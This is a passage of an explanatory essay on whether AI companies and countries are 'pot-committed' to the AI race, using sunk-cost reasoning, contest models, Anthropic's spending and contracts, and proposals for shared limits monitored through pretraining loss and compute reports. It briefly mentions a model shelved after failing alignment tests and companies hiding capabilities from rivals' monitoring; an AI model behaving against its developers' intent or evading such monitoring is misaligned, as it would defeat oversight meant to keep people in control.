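The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, whom Branwen quotes at length, emphasize that past spending can show how close a project is to success. Someone looking for a prize in one of ten boxes has a 10% chance with the first box, but a 50% chance with the ninth if the first eight were empty. The eight empty boxes are a good reason to continue because they have raised p.

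Information from past attempts can also be a reason to stop. Suppose a technical problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding the solution if one exists. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that a solution exists has fallen to 11%, and the next attempt has less than a 6% chance of success. In this case, "we have already tried three times" is a reason to quit. McAfee and colleagues point out that past investment is uninformative only in the special case where the chance of success stays exactly constant.

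They also argue that people with limited time may be right to stay with an old project, because they have fewer years to make up the time spent learning a new one. This concerns the alternatives, so it belongs in the exit value.

Damage to a company's reputation can also be a reason to continue. Suppose that abandoning the $30 million version of the project would cost the company $12 million in lost trust among suppliers. Its exit value would fall from $5 million to −$7 million, and continuing, at −$5 million, would become the better choice. This calculation should include the company's own losses but not its manager's embarrassment. Concorde, the supersonic airliner after which the sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, is a difficult case of this kind. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept both Britain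 and France from pulling out. Those obstacles were a reason for the public to keep paying to the extent that they made leaving expensive, but not if they only protected the politicians involved.

Branwen also argues for finishing things because people tend to be too optimistic about new projects, so someone who always moves to the most promising one may never complete anything or learn what it was worth. The economist Felix Hoeffler has suggested that humans pay attention to sunk costs for this reason, giving up some immediate gains to learn faster. That could justify a general habit of finishing projects, but not finishing one when there is nothing left to learn from it. This optimism is also a reason to be skeptical when a manager's estimate of the exit value depends on an exciting new idea.

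In *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a defense that does concern the past. Kelly argues that it can be reasonable to want earlier sacrifices, especially other people's, not to have been in vain, and that later events can affect whether they were. A poker player has no such reason to value chips they bet earlier over any others in the pot, but people may care about a project in this way. If they do, success is worth more to them, and the extra value belongs in V. In the $30 million case, that extra value would have to exceed $20 million to justify continuing, because the project has only a one-in-two chance of success. If the project failed anyway, the last $20 million would also have been spent in vain.

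## Are AI companies and countries pot-committed to the AI race?

The July 3, 2026 issue of the AI newsletter CO/AI, *Frontier Labs Pots are Committed*, applied the poker phrase to the companies building the most advanced AI models. It compared them to a player who should call even when probably beaten, because folding would forfeit everything already staked. Good pot odds can justify a call that usually loses, but the newsletter's reason is the sunk-cost fallacy, because chips no longer belong to the player once they are in the pot. The companies may be right to continue, but what they have already spent does not justify it.

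The comparison also fails because the AI race has no pot. The money an AI company spends on chips, buildings and electricity goes to suppliers, as the bids in a dollar auction go to the seller, and the company that builds the best model doesn't collect it. The prize is the future profit from AI, and more spending adds to it only by making AI more useful.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed $2.5 trillion to AI infrastructure, according to *the biggest bet in history*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post doesn't use the poker phrase, but it treats the spending as evidence that the companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive soon. That may be a fair guess about what they believe, although a company might also spend this much out of fear of its rivals. The spending gives the companies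 themselves no reason to continue, because an executive who took it as evidence that AGI was near would be using a belief to support itself.

### What a company would give up

Applying the project rule to an AI company requires deciding what "stopping" means, because the exit value depends on it. The company could close down, or it could keep selling its current models and stop training more powerful ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If it only stopped training more powerful models, it would keep some of that revenue until customers moved to better models elsewhere. Comparing racing only with closing down leaves out this revenue and makes stopping look worse than it is.

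Anthropic's operating expenses for the same quarter were $17.5 billion, and no decision can bring that money back. But past spending has left AI companies with assets they can still use, such as trained models, chips and data centers. These lower the remaining cost if a company continues, and raise its exit value if it can sell them or rent them out. Suppose a company's equipment would save it $10 billion in future costs but would sell for $6 billion. The equipment is then worth $4 billion more if the company continues than if it quits, whether the company paid $5 billion or $50 billion for it.

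The resale price may depend on who else is selling. AI hardware is specialized, and *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, models a bust in which companies have to sell it cheaply. A company that leaves the race while its rivals are still expanding could sell them its chips, but it may find few buyers if it waits until everyone else leaves. So although a low resale price is a reason to keep using equipment, a company that expects a low price next year has a reason to sell this year.

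### Contracts still to be paid

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, when it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. About $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that include termination rights or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. Some of the long-term contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

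These payments lie in the future and a company can sometimes avoid them, so they aren't a sunk cost. They aren't a pot either, because the money goes to the supplier and no rival can win it. But if the company must make a payment whether it continues or stops, that payment cancels out when comparing the two options, as a sunk cost does.

Suppose a company owes $20 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Continuing would cost another $10 billion and has a 50% chance of earning $40 billion, so on average the company would lose $10 billion from this point on. If it stops and resells the capacity for $5 billion, it loses $15 billion, so it should continue. If it can resell the capacity for $12 billion, it loses only $8 billion and should stop. If it can cancel the contract for a $3 billion fee, it loses only $3 billion by stopping. The right choice depends on how much of the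 $20 billion the company can recover or avoid paying.

A contract's headline value can therefore be a poor guide to how committed a company is. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes a deal for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either company can end with 90 days' notice. So at any time, Anthropic is bound to about three more months of payments, or $3.75 billion, unless other terms make leaving more expensive.

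Short-term contracts make it easier to stop, but they can be expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A longer contract lowers the remaining cost if the company continues, but raises the cost of stopping. The company should therefore ask whether the commitment is worth making before it signs, as a poker player should before an early bet.

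Anthropic's sales are a better argument for continuing than its past spending. Its quarterly revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue is about $68 billion, while its commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Another quarter of 47% growth, the latest rate, would almost close that gap, though Anthropic also has staff and other costs to pay. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and Anthropic warned investors that the spending might not lead to more revenue. These figures affect the chance and value of success, and they would matter just as much to a buyer who took over the company tomorrow.

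### How sound decisions can add up to a losing race

In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the BIS estimated that the five largest cloud-computing companies would spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026. It suggested that they might be spending so much partly because each expects a few companies to end up with most of the market. In the BIS's model of this contest, the sector's net surplus (revenue minus investment and debt payments) falls as each company invests more to improve its position. The surplus can drop below zero in a scenario where AI turns out half as productive as hoped and some of the financing is withdrawn.

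A much simpler contest shows why no company need be making a mistake. It uses a rule from the economist Gordon Tullock, which *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also adopts for its main example. Four companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If V is the prize and n the number of companies, none can do better by changing its own spending when each spends

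V(n − 1)/n²

or $18.75 billion here. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $25 billion, and so expects a profit of $6.25 billion.

If one company halves its spending and the others don't, its chance of winning falls to about 14% and its expected profit to $4.9 billion. If all four halve their spending, each still has a one-in-four chance of winning and an expected profit of $15.6 billion. So each company is right not to cut back alone, even though all four would gain by cutting back together.

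Suppose the companies spend $75 billion in total, and the prize then turns out to be worth only $50 billion. Together they have lost $25 billion. This can happen without any company committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because each spent the right amount given what it knew and what the others were doing.

*The AI investment race* uses a model fitted to company accounts and announced deals to estimate that investment in the actual AI race is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to price. These figures depend on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If a company that comes second or third can also make good money, spending more to come first is less worthwhile. If each company in the four-company example were sure of $15 billion and they competed only for the other $40 billion, each would spend $7.5 billion instead of $18.75 billion.

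So far, second place seems to be worth something. Several companies sell advanced models, and price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A monopolist would have had little reason to offer them. But this competition also makes the prize smaller, and it doesn't rule out a single winner later. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow quickly.

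The people who decide to continue may also not be the ones who lose money if it goes badly. Other firms often build data centers and lease them to the cloud companies on long contracts with exit clauses. The BIS warned that many suppliers and contractors could struggle to repay their debts if the cloud companies cut back. Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in AI developers, which in turn promise to buy their chips or computing power, so one firm's failure could spread to the others. If lenders and suppliers would bear part of the loss, continuing can be a good bet for a company's shareholders even if it is a bad one overall.

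### Countries

The investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma argued in the Financial Times in October 2025 that the United States had become one big bet on AI. By Sharma's figures, AI investment accounted for about 40% of US economic growth that year, and AI companies for 80% of the gains in US stocks. BIS cites estimates that AI-related investment added roughly one percentage point to growth in 2025. The argument is that the country depends too much on AI to let the spending stop.

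Lost jobs and a falling stock market would be future costs of stopping, so they belong in the exit value. But they can also be a reason to stop sooner, because in *The AI investment race*, larger booms end in more disruptive busts. Suppose that a slowdown now would cost the economy $300 billion, while two more years of building would create a 50% chance of a bust costing $900 billion. The expected cost of waiting is $450 billion, so fear of a recession would be a reason to slow down now. The benefits of AI might still outweigh the $150 billion difference, but someone would have to estimate them. BIS compares the boom to the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, all of which drew in more money than the returns could justify and ended in recessions.

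The argument from rivalry with China is about security as well as money. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A poker player who folds can lose nothing more in that hand, but a country that stops building advanced AI may still face a rival that continues, and could end up weaker than it is now. Its exit value could be far below zero, which would make continuing worthwhile even with a poor chance of winning.

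This is a much better argument than an appeal to what the United States has already invested, and it would apply equally if the country had invested nothing. Its strength depends on how much a lead is worth. If the first country to build AI that can improve itself would pull ahead for good, coming second might be disastrous. If the other country could catch up within months, the advantage would be temporary, and the runner-up would still get most of the medical and economic benefits. The argument supports having capable AI developers in the country, but not necessarily keeping every company in business or every data center project on schedule. A government could let an overextended company fail and allow others to buy its chips and hire its researchers.

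### When everyone shares the risk

A poker player can lose only a stack. If advanced AI caused a catastrophe, the losses could fall on everyone, including people who never had a stake in the race. The project rule then needs another term. If continuing raises the chance of a catastrophe by q, and the catastrophe would do harm D, the company should continue when

pV − R − qD > E

Suppose continuing raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but, leaving that risk aside, is worth $50 billion more to a company than stopping. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the added risk costs $100 billion on average, and the company should stop. But if only $500 billion of the harm would fall on the company and its owners, their share of that average cost is $5 billion, so they would gain from continuing even though it would leave the world worse off.

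Competition can lead companies to race even when winning is bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. With enough competitors, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. For example, suppose that whoever builds AGI creates a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $100 billion, and that winning is worth $10 billion. If someone is going to build it, each company would rather be the winner, who can expect to lose $10 billion, than one of the others, who can expect to lose $20 billion. But all of them would be better off if nobody built it.

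This also explains why a careful developer might stay in. In the formula, q is how much the company's own decision changes the risk. If its rivals would build the same system anyway, leaving might barely reduce the danger, and if they are less careful, leaving might increase it. That is a legitimate forward-looking reason to stay, but it is easy to abuse because any company can believe that it is the careful one. The company also has to consider whether its own progress makes the others hurry. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, in the same model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety can lead its competitors to slow down too. Slowing down alone may therefore achieve more than a company would expect if it assumed that its rivals would carry on regardless, provided they believe the promise.

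### Slowing down together

At least one company has held back a model despite the money it had already spent developing it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But OpenAI stayed in the race and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

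OpenAI went further in its November 30 statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. A company that means this isn't pot-committed, because it would stop if continuing meant surrendering that control. But the statement doesn't show that OpenAI would stop when a rival was ahead, and Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

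Companies that agree to slow down together can keep their places in the race, as the four companies did when they all halved their spending, whereas a player who folds gives the pot to the others. The closest move in poker is for both players to check, or pass without betting, so that they stay in the hand and see the next card without risking more chips. A company might therefore be right both to refuse to stop alone and to accept a joint limit, and neither choice depends on how much it has spent.

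Such an agreement is hard to keep because each company can make more by breaking it. In the four-company example, suppose three companies keep spending half the original amount and the fourth returns to $18.75 billion. The fourth then has a 40% chance of winning and an expected profit of $21.25 billion, compared with $15.6 billion if it keeps to the agreement. So the others need a way to see what it is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Rival governments have the same problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotage, which would also require each country to know roughly what the other was building.

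OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's own figures, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sharing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate.

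Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve problems. A company could stay within a limit on pretraining loss and put more of its computing power into that stage instead. Anthropic separately proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies report how they divide their computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. If detailed enough, those reports could reveal such a shift.
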